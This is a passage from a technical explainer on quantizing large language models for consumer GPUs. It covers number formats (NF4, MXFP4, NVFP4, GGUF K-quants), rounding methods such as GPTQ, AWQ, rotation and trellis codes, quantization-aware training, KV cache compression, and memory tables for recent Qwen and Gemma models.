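Integer formats space their levels evenly, although most weights in a trained model are close to zero and few are large. NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, spaces its levels to match a bell curve. Dettmers and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as part of QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning quantized models. The weights are scaled to between −1 and 1, and NF4's 16 levels cover that range with gaps of about 0.08 near zero and about 0.3 at the ends.

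NF4 normally stores one 32-bit scale for each block of 64 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Double quantization reduces this by quantizing the scales too. Each scale shrinks to 8 bits, and every 256 scales share one additional 32-bit scale. The overhead per weight falls from 0.5 bits to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or about 0.13 bits, and the total falls to 4.13 bits. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this saves about 1.3 GB.

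MXFP4 and NVFP4 store each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. *BATQuant* (2026) lists the possible values as zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The values are closer together near zero, so rounding is coarser for the largest weights. For example, a value of 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 1 either way.

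The two formats differ in their scales. MXFP4, an open standard, stores an 8-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. The scale can only be a power of two, which often fits the block badly. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.52. Dividing it by a scale of 1/16 would give 8.3, which is above the highest level, 6, so the program has to use 1/8. That gives 4.2, and the level 6 goes unused.

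NVIDIA's NVFP4 allows scales between the powers of two, so the largest weight in a block can be scaled close to 6. It also halves the block to 16 weights, which raises storage to 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight. *SharQ* (2026) gives the same two totals and states that the smaller blocks reduce the damage from outliers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) adds that fewer small values round to zero, as five of the weights did in the example above.

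The finer scale has a narrower range, though, so NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for each whole table of weights, chosen so that the largest block scale fits. Millions of weights share this extra scale, so it adds almost no memory. Rounding the block scales to 8 bits does little harm. According to an earlier analysis that *OCGQuant* (2026) cites, most of the quality loss comes from rounding the weights themselves.

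### K-quants and names like Q4_K_M

Many hobbyists download models as GGUF files, the format llama.cpp reads, and most of the file names contain a code such as Q4_K_M. The Q stands for quantized, and the 4 is the number of bits used for most weights. The K marks a family of formats called K-quants, and the M means medium, between small (S) and large (L).

K-quants apply the idea of double quantization to blocks of integers. They group 256 weights into a super-block, divide it into smaller blocks, and quantize the scales of those blocks too. In Q4_K, each of the eight smaller blocks has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and the super-block has two 16-bit numbers that scale them. This adds (8 × 12 + 32) ÷ 256 = 0.5 bits per weight, so Q4_K takes 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0, which has no offset. The program's volunteer developers worked out these formats by trial, and *Llamas on the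 Web* (2026) notes that nobody ever fully explained their design choices.

| Format | Stored value | Weights per block | Scale data | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8-bit integer | 32 | 16-bit scale | 8.5 |
| Q6_K | 6-bit integer | 16, in groups of 256 | 8-bit scale; 16 bits per group | 6.56 |
| Q4_1 | 4-bit integer | 32 | 16-bit scale, 16-bit offset | 5.0 |
| Q4_0 | 4-bit integer | 32 | 16-bit scale | 4.5 |
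| Q4_K | 4-bit integer | 32, in groups of 256 | 6-bit scale, 6-bit offset; 32 bits per group | 4.5 |
| NVFP4 | 4-bit float | 16 | 8-bit scale | 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 4-bit float | 32 | 8-bit scale | 4.25 |
| NF4 with double quantization | 4-bit, bell-curve levels | 64 | 8-bit scale; 32 bits per 256 scales | 4.13 |

The last letter of the code describes a mixture of formats. A Q4_K_M file stores most weights in Q4_K but uses Q6_K for some that are more sensitive to rounding. The Q6_K weights are in the table that produces the final scores, about half of the tables that compute the attention values, and about half of the tables at the end of each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, they make up about 19% of the weights, which raises the average from 4.5 to 4.89 bits per weight. Kurt converted this model to 13 llama.cpp formats, and the Q4_K_M file was 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original,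 which also works out to 4.89 bits per weight.

The gap between nominal and actual bits per weight is even larger for Q3_K_M. By the same calculation, Kurt's Q3_K_M file averages 4.0 bits per weight, so going from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_M saves 18% rather than the 25% you would expect from going from 4 bits to 3.

### Formats that also shrink activations

Most 4-bit formats quantize only a model's weights, not its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. The llama.cpp formats and NF4 work this way, as does AWQ, a popular method for choosing the rounding. The card reads the 4-bit weights from memory, expands them to 16 bits on the chip and multiplies them by 16-bit activations. Model names often include "W4A16", which stands for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

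Quantizing the activations as well as the weights saves little additional memory. Between two layers of Qwen3.8-27B, the activations for one token are 5,120 numbers, or about 10 KB in BF16. Quantizing them speeds up arithmetic, because a card can multiply in a small format only when both numbers are in that format. Models published in NVFP4 usually have 4-bit activations as well as 4-bit weights, and a card with circuits for NVFP4 multiplies them directly. This helps mainly with prefill and large batches.

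| Cards | Formats that the matrix units multiply directly |
|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 50 | BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8, MXFP4, NVFP4 |
| GeForce RTX 40 | BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8, INT4 |
| GeForce RTX 30 | BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4 |
| Radeon RX 9000, AI PRO R9700 | BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8, INT4 |
| Arc B580, Arc Pro B70 | BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4 |

INT8 and INT4 are 8-bit and 4-bit integers. The INT4 circuits in older cards help little with W4A16 models, whose activations are still 16-bit. A card without native support for any of these formats can still store a model in them if the software expands the weights before computing with them, so a used RTX 3090 gets the full memory saving. Knoop and Holtmann describe MXFP4 as the portable choice for this reason and used it for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model designed to run in 16 GB.

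The KV cache can be quantized separately from the weights, and storing it in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. Knoop and Holtmann did this to run contexts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens on 16 GB cards that could otherwise hold only shorter ones.

### Why files shrink less than the bit count suggests

Four-bit files are rarely a quarter the size of the original, partly because of the scales but mostly because their makers leave some of the model at higher precision. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, publishes a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that takes 19.6 GB. At exactly four bits, 27 billion weights would take 13.5 GB. Most of the difference comes from two vocabulary tables, one for reading tokens and another for scoring them, which FriendliAI keeps in BF16. Each table has 248,320 entries with 5,120 numbers each, so together they hold 2.5 billion weights and take 5.1 GB. The image-reading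 part and a small add-on that guesses several tokens ahead also stay in BF16.

Some versions are quantized much less than their labels suggest. NVIDIA's NVFP4 version of Gemma 4 31B, Google's largest current open model, takes 32.7 GB according to Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, compared with 61 GB in 16 bits. That averages 8.6 bits per weight in a file labeled as 4-bit. vLLM, a widely used inference engine, lists 19 GB for the same model in NVFP4, about what the format itself would require. The size of the actual file is therefore a better guide for a buyer than the label.

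Official estimates can also be too low. In Google's memory table for Gemma 4, every 4-bit figure is exactly a quarter of the 16-bit one, which leaves no room for scales. The table lists 6.7 GB for the 12B model, including a 20% allowance for overhead. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.65 GB for the weights alone. That figure is for Google's own Q4_0 version, which the company trained further while simulating the rounding.

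Lookup tables don't have to be in memory, because the card needs only a few rows of them for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4, 2026, has about 35 billion main parameters and another 20.5 billion in a table of common word sequences, according to Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*. According to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* guide, the 8-bit download is 62.3 GB, but only 40.5 GB has to be in memory. The other 21.8 GB is the table, at 8.5 bits per weight, and can stay on the computer's solid-state drive.

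### Which models fit on which cards

The table below covers the newest Qwen and Gemma models at each size, plus Qwen3-8B from 2025 for comparison. Each cell gives the total memory, in GB, needed for the weights, a 16-bit KV cache for one user and 1 GB of working space. The number in brackets is the memory of the smallest card that fits this total, out of 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 GB. A dash means that none of these cards is large enough.

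| Model | Context | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,192 | 9.3 (12) | 5.5 (8) | 3.7 (8) | 3.3 (8) |
| | 32,768 | 10.1 (12) | 6.3 (8) | 4.5 (8) | 4.1 (8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | 18.6 (24) | 10.9 (12) | 7.2 (8) | 6.3 (8) |
| | 32,768 | 22.2 (24) | 14.5 (16) | 10.9 (12) | 9.9 (12) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8,192 | 19.3 (24) | 10.8 (12) | 6.8 (8) | 5.8 (8) |
| | 32,768 | 20.1 (24) | 11.6 (12) | 7.6 (8) | 6.6 (8) |
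| Gemma 4 12B | 8,192 | 25.1 (32) | 13.9 (16) | 8.9 (12) | 7.2 (8) |
| | 32,768 | 25.3 (32) | 14.2 (16) | 9.2 (12) | 7.5 (8) |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8,192 | 51.8 (–) | 28.1 (32) | 17.5 (24) | 13.9 (16) |
| | 32,768 | 52.0 (–) | 28.4 (32) | 17.8 (24) | 14.2 (16) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8,192 | 55.5 (–) | 30.2 (32) | 18.1 (24) | 15.0 (16) |
| | 32,768 | 57.1 (–) | 31.8 (32) | 19.7 (24) | 16.6 (24) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8,192 | 63.5 (–) | 34.7 (–) | 21.3 (24) | 17.5 (24) |
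| | 32,768 | 64.6 (–) | 35.8 (–) | 22.4 (24) | 18.6 (24) |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 8,192 | 71.5 (–) | 42.0 (–) | 22.0 (24) | 18.7 (24) |
| | 32,768 | 73.1 (–) | 43.6 (–) | 23.6 (24) | 20.3 (24) |

For most models, the 8-, 4- and 3-bit columns use the average bits per weight of Kurt's Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_M files, which are 8.5, 4.9 and 4.0. The 4-bit Gemma figures use Google's own file sizes, and the quantized Qwen4 figures use the smallest sizes Unsloth lists, with the lookup table on the drive. The image-reading parts of the models would add up to about 1 GB.

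The cache sizes are exact for Qwen3-8B and estimates for some of the other models. Qwen lists 16 layers in Qwen3.8-27B that keep keys and values for the whole text, with 4 KV heads of size 256. By the earlier formula, that is 65,536 bytes per token, less than half of what Qwen3-8B needs, though Qwen3.8-27B is more than three times as large. The table assumes half as many such layers for the two Qwen3.5 models, and the same cache for Qwen4 as for Qwen3.8-27B. The Gemma figures for 32,768 tokens are double the 8-bit sizes in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, and those for 8,192 tokens are assumed to be half the 32,768-token figures.

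A 24 GB card can hold every model in the table at 4 bits, even with 32,768 tokens of context, which explains much of the demand for used RTX 3090s. A 32 GB card can also hold the 26B and 27B models at 8 bits, though the 27B barely fits. A 16 GB card can hold either Gemma 4 12B at 8 bits or a model twice its size at 3 bits. With 32,768 tokens of context, an 8-bit cache would reduce the memory needed for Qwen3.8-27B at 3 bits from 16.6 to 15.6 GB, just small enough for a 16 GB card.

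## How do quantization methods keep rounding errors small?

Rounding every weight to the nearest available value is quick and requires no data. It works well at 8 bits and usually tolerably at 4, but at 3 bits it can ruin a model. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) rounded OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits with one scale per row of weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 10.86 to about 5,800. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With the same scales but better choices of which weights to round up or down, perplexity rose only to 14.86.

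The better choice comes from looking at a layer's output instead of its weights. A layer multiplies a table of weights, W, by its inputs, X. If Ŵ is the rounded table, the error in the output is

‖WX − ŴX‖²

which means squaring every difference between the two outputs and adding up the squares. An error in a weight does no harm if its input is always close to zero, and errors in two weights can cancel each other. To find out what the inputs usually look like, the conversion program runs some sample text, called calibration data, through the model.

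### GPTQ: correcting the weights not yet rounded

GPTQ goes through each row of weights in order. It rounds one weight and then adjusts all the later ones to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible. The adjustment is

δ = −(w − rounded w) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹), where H = 2XXᵀ

Here w is the weight in position q, and H records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together in the calibration data. H covers only the weights that GPTQ has not yet fixed. For a row of two weights, the formula reduces to

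change in w₂ = (w₁ − rounded w₁) × (x₁·x₂) ÷ (x₂·x₂)

Suppose two weights are 0.34 and 0.33, and the available values are multiples of 0.1. Across two calibration tokens, the first weight's inputs are x₁ = (2, 1) and the second's are x₂ = (1, 2), so x₁·x₂ = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and x₂·x₂ = 1 + 4 = 5. GPTQ rounds 0.34 to 0.3, an error of 0.04, and adds 0.04 × 4/5 = 0.032 to the second weight. This raises the second weight to 0.362, which rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3.

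| | Weights | Output, first token | Output, second token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34, 0.33 | 1.01 | 1.00 | – |
| Nearest values | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0221 |
| GPTQ | 0.3, 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.0101 |
| Best possible | 0.4, 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.0081 |

GPTQ halves the output error, although the second weight ends up further from its original value. It misses the best solution because it never revisits a weight it has already rounded. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) identifies GPTQ with Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method for finding a nearby point in a regular grid. That algorithm also gives good answers but not always the best one. Newer methods try to get closer to the best solution. *ReQuant* (2026) refines the rounding choices on the same grid, and *G²PTQ* (2026) changes how later weights compensate.

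Methods before GPTQ also compensated for errors, but they chose a separate order for rounding the weights in each row, which made them too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works about as well. All the rows can then share one calculation of H⁻¹, which makes the method thousands of times faster on a large table. They calibrated on 128 pieces of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. On one A100, quantizing a 7-billion-parameter model took 10 minutes and a 13-billion-parameter model 21 minutes. The program loads one part of the model at a time, so the card never has to hold the whole 16-bit model. The finished model runs as fast as one with plain rounding, since only the stored integers differ.

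Mixture-of-experts models need more calibration text because each token reaches only a few experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPTQ's 262,144 calibration tokens would give each expert about 16,000 on average and the least-used ones far fewer. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) notes that if an expert receives fewer tokens than it has inputs, those tokens don't provide enough information to compute H⁻¹ without an artificial correction.

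### AWQ: scaling up the weights that matter most

All the weights that multiply the same input form a channel, and a few channels matter much more than the rest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *AWQ* by rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, with a scale for every 128 weights. Plain rounding gave a perplexity of 23.54. Keeping 1% of the channels in 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when the researchers chose the channels with the largest inputs. Choosing those with the largest weights gave 22.37, hardly better than plain rounding, and choosing at random gave 24.23.

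A table that mixes 16-bit and 3-bit weights is awkward to run quickly, so AWQ protects the important channels in another way. It multiplies their weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching inputs by s:

(w × s) × (x ÷ s) = w × x

AWQ multiplies a weight by a factor s before rounding and divides its input by s, two changes that would cancel exactly if nothing were rounded. The stored weight is still off by about a quarter of a step on average, but the smaller input reduces the resulting error in the output by a factor of s. Take the weight 0.04 from the example block in the last section, where the step was 0.10, and suppose its input is 10. It should contribute 0.4 to the output, but plain rounding stores the weight as 0, so it contributes nothing. With s = 2, AWQ rounds 0.08 to 0.1 and multiplies that by 5, which gives 0.5 and reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.1.

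This works unless the enlarged weight is the largest in its block, in which case the step grows for the whole block. When Lin and colleagues doubled the top 1% of channels, perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.92, but quadrupling them gave 12.36 because the step grew in a fifth of the blocks. To balance these effects, AWQ sets each channel's factor to the average size of its input raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries a range of powers and keeps the one with the smallest output error.

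The search requires no training. The division by s usually adds no computation when the model runs, because the program can build it into the preceding operation. AWQ also uses much less information from the calibration data than GPTQ does, only one average per channel. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely to fit the sample text too closely and do worse on other kinds of text.

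### Importance matrices in llama.cpp

An importance matrix also protects the channels with large inputs, but it does so through the choice of each block's scale. The scale doesn't have to fit the largest weight exactly. A slightly smaller one clips that weight and rounds the others more finely, which is a good trade if the large weight's input is usually tiny. A tool that comes with llama.cpp runs calibration text through the model and saves the results in a file for the conversion program to use. vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* describes a similar method for that engine, which tries out different ranges and keeps the one with the smallest value of

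error = sum of (average x² × |rounded w − w|ᵖ)

With p = 2, this is a simplified version of GPTQ's objective. Expanding ‖WX − ŴX‖² gives a term for each weight's own error and a term for each pair of weights. The importance matrix keeps only the individual terms, so it cannot make errors cancel, but it needs much less data. For a table with 5,120 inputs, it stores 5,120 numbers, while H has 26 million.

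vLLM also publishes a small comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights in blocks of 128:

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 6.24 |
| Plain rounding | 6.96 |
| GPTQ | 6.92 |
| AWQ | 6.89 |
| Importance weighting | 6.85 |
| GPTQ with importance weighting | 6.83 |

Even the best combination recovers only 0.13 of the 0.72 that plain rounding loses. In Frantar and colleagues' 4-bit test with OPT-6.7B, GPTQ recovered more than half of the loss (plain rounding gave 12.10, GPTQ 11.39 and the original model 10.86). Block size probably explains most of the difference. That test used one scale for a whole row, whereas small blocks already prevent much of the damage that GPTQ would otherwise repair. But the models also differ, and vLLM's comparison covers only one model and one text.

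### Rotation: spreading outliers over many channels

Rounding activations to 4 bits is harder than rounding weights, because a few channels in the activations can be many times larger than the others. Rotation methods mix the channels so that each one carries a share of every outlier. Let Q be a rotation matrix, which means that multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ changes nothing. Then

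(XQ)(QᵀW) = XW

The layer computes the same output, but the program rounds XQ and QᵀW instead of X and W.

For example, suppose four activations are 10, 1, −1 and 2. One suitable rotation adds and subtracts them in four different patterns and halves the results:

- (10 + 1 − 1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6
- (10 − 1 − 1 − 2) ÷ 2 = 3
- (10 + 1 + 1 − 2) ÷ 2 = 5
- (10 − 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6

The largest value has fallen from 10 to 6, so the rounding step is 40% smaller. The four patterns form a Hadamard matrix, which contains only plus and minus signs, so it is fast to apply. Programs also flip the signs of some values at random beforehand, because the values could otherwise add up to a new outlier.

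*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) builds most of the rotations into the weights in advance. This works because the normalizing step between layers divides the activations by their overall length, which a rotation doesn't change. The remaining rotations have to be computed while the model runs. According to Jokar, they take under a tenth of the run time when the software merges them with the rounding step, and nearly four times as much when it runs them separately. On an A100, QuaRot took 5 minutes to rotate Llama 2 70B and another 2 hours to round its weights with GPTQ.

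Quantizing weights, activations and KV cache to 4 bits with QuaRot raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 6.10. SmoothQuant, an earlier method that only rescales channels, raised it to 83.12. QuaRot also lowered the 7B model's average score on six tests from 69.8% to 65.6%, though the 70B model lost only about one point. With QuaRot, prefill ran about twice as fast as in 16 bits in a single-layer test on an RTX 3090. SpinQuant learns its rotation instead of drawing it at random, using what *DFRot* (2024) describes as Cayley optimization, which keeps the matrix a valid rotation throughout training. In Jokar's collected figures, SpinQuant reached a perplexity of 5.96 on Llama 2 7B.

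Rotation has much less to offer when the activations stay in 16 bits, as they do in most files that hobbyists download. Its value also depends on the number format. Jokar reproduces these average scores on four tests for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with weights and activations in 4 bits:

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Rotation across all channels | 62.9% | 74.1% |
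| Rotation within each block | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| Rotation within each block, plus GPTQ | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| 16-bit original | 78.9% | 78.9% |

QuaRot's rotation works well with integer formats but makes MXFP4 worse, and Jokar does not establish why. NVFP4 hardly benefits from any rotation, because its small blocks and precise scales already limit the damage from outliers. An owner of an RTX 50 card can therefore use an ordinary, unrotated NVFP4 model.

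### Codebooks and trellises: rounding weights in groups

With 2 bits, a single weight can take only four values, so two weights have 16 combinations in a square grid. Most weights are small, so the grid wastes some combinations on its corners, where both weights are large. A codebook method rounds the two weights as a pair and can place its 16 points wherever pairs are most common. Larger groups use the bits even better, but the codebook grows quickly. For eight weights at 2 bits each, it needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 entries.

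AQLM stores such a codebook in full, which takes 1 MiB, too much to fit in the card's fastest cache. QuIP# uses a highly symmetrical pattern of points called the E8 lattice, which makes its codebook 256 times smaller. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither method is practical for groups of more than eight weights, and replaces the codebook with a trellis.

In a trellis code, neighboring weights share some of their stored bits. Tseng and colleagues give an example with four possible values, where 00 stands for 0.5, 01 for 0.1, 10 for 0.8 and 11 for 0.3. To decode the string 0010110, the program reads two bits at a time but moves forward by only one. It reads 00, 01, 10, 01, 11 and 10, so the six weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The last bit repeats the first, so it doesn't have to be stored. The six weights therefore take up six bits, but each weight can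 take four values instead of the two that one bit normally allows.

Each choice limits the next one. After 00, only 00 or 01 can follow. The conversion program therefore looks for the sequence with the smallest total error, using the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps the best path to each state and discards the rest. QTIP's real codes read 16 bits at a time and move forward by 2 for each weight. They calculate each weight's value from those 16 bits with two to four instructions, so they need little or no lookup table. This suits a single user because the card has plenty of idle arithmetic capacity during decode.

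QTIP first rotates the weights so that they follow a bell curve, the shape that its codes fit best. Tseng and colleagues measured the average squared error at 2 bits for numbers that follow this curve. The best method of rounding each value separately gave 0.118, QuIP#'s codebook 0.089 and QTIP 0.069. No 2-bit method can go below 0.063, so QTIP removes almost 90% of the avoidable error in rounding values separately.

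These methods make a large difference to a whole model at 2 bits. In results for Llama 2 7B that Jokar reproduces from the QuIP# paper, perplexity was 5.47 in 16 bits, 6.66 with QuIP# in 2 bits, and 37.4 with OmniQuant, which rounds weights one at a time. A version of QuIP# without the codebook or any further training scored 12.3, so the rotation and GPTQ-style correction accounted for most of the improvement. OmniQuant also used no small blocks, which somewhat inflates the gap. *CurveTQ* (2026), a newer trellis method, notes that at 2 bits a round of training after quantization helps more than switching between any two codes. At 4 bits, QuIP# scored 5.56 and AWQ 6.15.

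Some of these methods are expensive to apply. Converting a 70-billion-parameter model with AQLM takes an estimated 720 GPU-hours on A100s and costs about $850, according to the documentation for turboderp-org's *ExLlamaV3*, an inference engine for gaming cards. ExLlamaV3's EXL3 format is a simplified version of QTIP, designed to make conversion easy. One EXL3 file from this year, *Qwen3.8-27B EXL3 8.0bpw*, was calibrated with only the 512,000 tokens of text that come with the program.

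### Quantization-aware training

All the methods so far quantize a finished model without training it further. Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding. Training normally calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weight accordingly. But a slight change usually leaves the rounded weight the same, so the calculated effect is zero and the model doesn't learn.

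The usual solution is the straight-through gradient. The program keeps an unrounded copy of every weight and repeats these steps:

1. It rounds the copy and runs the model with the rounded weights.
2. It works out how each rounded weight should change to reduce the error.
3. It applies that change to the unrounded copy, as if the rounding had not happened.

Suppose the copy is 0.34, the available values are multiples of 0.1, and each step raises the weight by 0.004. The model still uses 0.3 after two steps. After the third, the copy is 0.352 and the rounded weight becomes 0.4. The method needs as much memory as ordinary training, or slightly more, so it is mostly used by the companies that make the models. Users download the result, which runs like any other file in the same format.

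Google has released Gemma models trained with quantization-aware training since 2025. For Gemma 3, it trained for about 5,000 more steps to match the unquantized model's token probabilities, and reported that this reduced the increase in perplexity from Q4_0 by 54%. Learning from another model's probabilities is called distillation. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) applies distillation to NVFP4, and *QATFactory* (2026) is a software framework for both kinds of training. *BCJR-QAT* (2026) extends quantization-aware training to trellis codes by replacing the hard choice of a path with a smooth approximation.

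OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models with the experts, which hold most of the weights, in the 4-bit MXFP4 format during the final stages. The attention tables, the vocabulary tables and the router, which picks the experts for each token, use 16-bit weights. OpenAI did not publish a 16-bit version of the experts, so outsiders can't measure how much the rounding reduced quality. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also used quantization-aware training for the 4-bit integer experts in Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model.

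Ternary models take quantization furthest, allowing each weight only three values. In Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, every weight in the main tables is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale that the whole table shares. Three possible values carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, which gives the model its name. A program can pack five weights into one byte, or 1.6 bits per weight, because their 3⁵ = 243 combinations fit within the byte's 256 possible values. Multiplying by these weights requires only addition and subtraction, but gaming cards have no special circuits for it, so the main benefit on them is the smaller size.

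Microsoft trained BitNet with ternary weights from the start. Its largest public version, released in 2025, has about 2 billion parameters and performed about as well as 16-bit models of similar size in the company's tests. The main obstacle for users is that ternary models must be specially trained, and few companies have trained any. Researchers are also trying to convert finished models, and *All for 1-Bit* (2026) aims to do this at one bit per weight without retraining.

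### Which methods people use now

The choice of method mostly follows from the choice of software:

| Download | How its maker reduced the error | Typical software |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, such as Q4_K_M | A search for each block's scale, often with an importance matrix | llama.cpp |
| AWQ or GPTQ | Scaled channels or corrected weights | vLLM |
| NVFP4 | Small blocks with precise scales, usually no rotation | vLLM on RTX 50 cards |
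| EXL3 | Rotation and a trellis code | ExLlamaV3 |
| Gemma in Q4_0, gpt-oss in MXFP4 | Quantization-aware training | llama.cpp, vLLM |

Importance matrices are common in GGUF files, such as Atomic Chat's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, which was made from a Meta model released in August 2026. Qwen's documentation suggests using an importance matrix or AWQ's scales when the errors of ordinary llama.cpp files are too large, and Qwen also publishes some AWQ models. Among ExLlama users, EXL3 is replacing the older EXL2. The volunteer who runs *EXL3 Quantization Requests* considers EXL3 better in every way and gives EXL2 requests the lowest priority.

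Rotation is much more common in research than in published weights. Jokar found that large mixture-of-experts models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek store their 4-bit weights without it, relying instead on small blocks, training, and higher precision for sensitive tables. Meta has released one version of a model with SpinQuant's rotations and GPTQ, and another that it trained with the rounding instead of rotating. Training can apparently replace rotation for weights. At 4 bits, a user can reasonably choose whichever file suits their software, but at 2 or 3 bits the quantization method matters a great deal.

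### Quantizing the KV cache

The software has to round keys and values as each new token arrives, so there is no time for a long search. Keys are harder to round accurately because certain channels are large for nearly every token, while values are more even. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) found that in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the value channels differed less in their sensitivity to errors and were less correlated with one another than the key channels.

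Errors in keys and values also have different effects. A key determines how much attention the model pays to a token, so an error in a key can direct attention to the wrong part of the text. An error in a value changes only what that token contributes, and errors across many tokens partly average out.

Suppose three tokens have keys of (0.2, 9.8), (−0.3, 10.1) and (0.5, 9.9). With 4 bits and one scale per token, the rounding step is about 1.4, so the first number in every key rounds to zero. With one scale per channel, the first channel has a step of about 0.07, and its three numbers stay distinct. KIVI and KVQuant, two methods from 2024, therefore use one scale per channel for keys, though they use one per token for values.

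A scale per channel has to cover several tokens, but the model produces them one at a time. According to *OScaR* (2026), KIVI keeps the most recent tokens in full precision until it has enough to quantize together. KVQuant rounds the keys before the model adds information about each token's position, because that step mixes pairs of channels and blurs the pattern of outliers. It can also keep the most extreme 1% of the numbers in 16 bits.

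Jokar reproduces KVQuant's results for the original LLaMA 7B, whose perplexity with a 16-bit cache was 5.68. The weights stayed in 16 bits.

| Cache method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale per token | 5.98 | 10.87 | 11,779 |
| Small blocks within each token | 5.73 | 5.93 | 11.09 |
| KVQuant | 5.72 | 5.87 | 7.23 |
| KVQuant with 1% in 16 bits | 5.69 | 5.75 | 6.01 |

At 4 bits, quantizing in small blocks works almost as well as the more complicated methods. Eight bits should be even safer. When Ashkboos and colleagues quantized the weights, activations and cache of Llama 2 7B all to 8 bits, perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.50.

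Rotation is another way to deal with the outliers. Software can rotate both the keys and the queries without changing the result of comparing them. llama.cpp now does this by default for a quantized cache when the head size is a multiple of 64, as it is in Qwen3-8B. *Dual-QK* (2026) describes TurboQuant, a recent method that combines a random rotation with unevenly spaced levels. But *KVarN* (2026) finds that the method with the smallest average error doesn't give the best answers, because outliers matter more than their share of the error suggests.

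Perplexity can also make a quantized cache look better than it is. In a perplexity test the model reads existing text, but when it reasons at length, it builds on its own earlier mistakes. OSCAR (unrelated to *OScaR*) chooses its rotation based on which errors the queries are most sensitive to. Jokar reports that with Qwen3-8B and about 2.28 bits per number, OSCAR averaged 69% on five reasoning tests, 1.4 points below the 16-bit cache. An ordinary Hadamard rotation with the same number of bits scored 10%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, OSCAR lost 3.8 points, so quantizing the cache seems to hurt smaller models more.

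The keys and values don't need the same number of bits. *RateQuant* (2026) measured every head in Qwen3-8B and found that each additional bit reduces the error by a roughly constant factor, but that factor differs between keys and values. The best division of bits also depends on the quantization method, so giving the keys more bits isn't always best.

The table shows how much memory a smaller cache saves with Qwen3-8B. The 8-bit and 4-bit columns include scales for blocks of 32, and the last column uses OSCAR's 2.28 bits.

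| Text in the cache | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2.28-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 4.8 GB | 2.6 GB | 1.4 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 131,072 tokens, or four users with 32,768 each | 19.3 GB | 10.3 GB | 5.4 GB | 2.8 GB |

With 4-bit weights and 1 GB of working space, four users with full contexts would need about 25 GB with a 16-bit cache, which requires a 32 GB card, or 11.5 GB with a 4-bit cache, which fits on a 12 GB card. The savings are smaller for newer models. For one user of Qwen3.8-27B with 32,768 tokens, a 4-bit cache saves only half a gigabyte more than an 8-bit one. An 8-bit cache is the sensible first step for most people. A 4-bit cache is worth trying for several users or very long texts, preferably after a test on long answers like those the model will have to write.

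## How much quality does a quantized model lose?

Rounding shifts a model's predictions slightly at nearly every token. At 8 bits these shifts rarely change an answer, but at 2 bits they often ruin it. Some researchers report no loss of quality at 4 bits, the most common choice, while others report serious damage. Both can be right because the result depends on the model's size, the quantization method, the task and how they measure quality.

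### Perplexity, divergence and accuracy

The last section compared methods by perplexity, which has this formula:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability of the actual next token))

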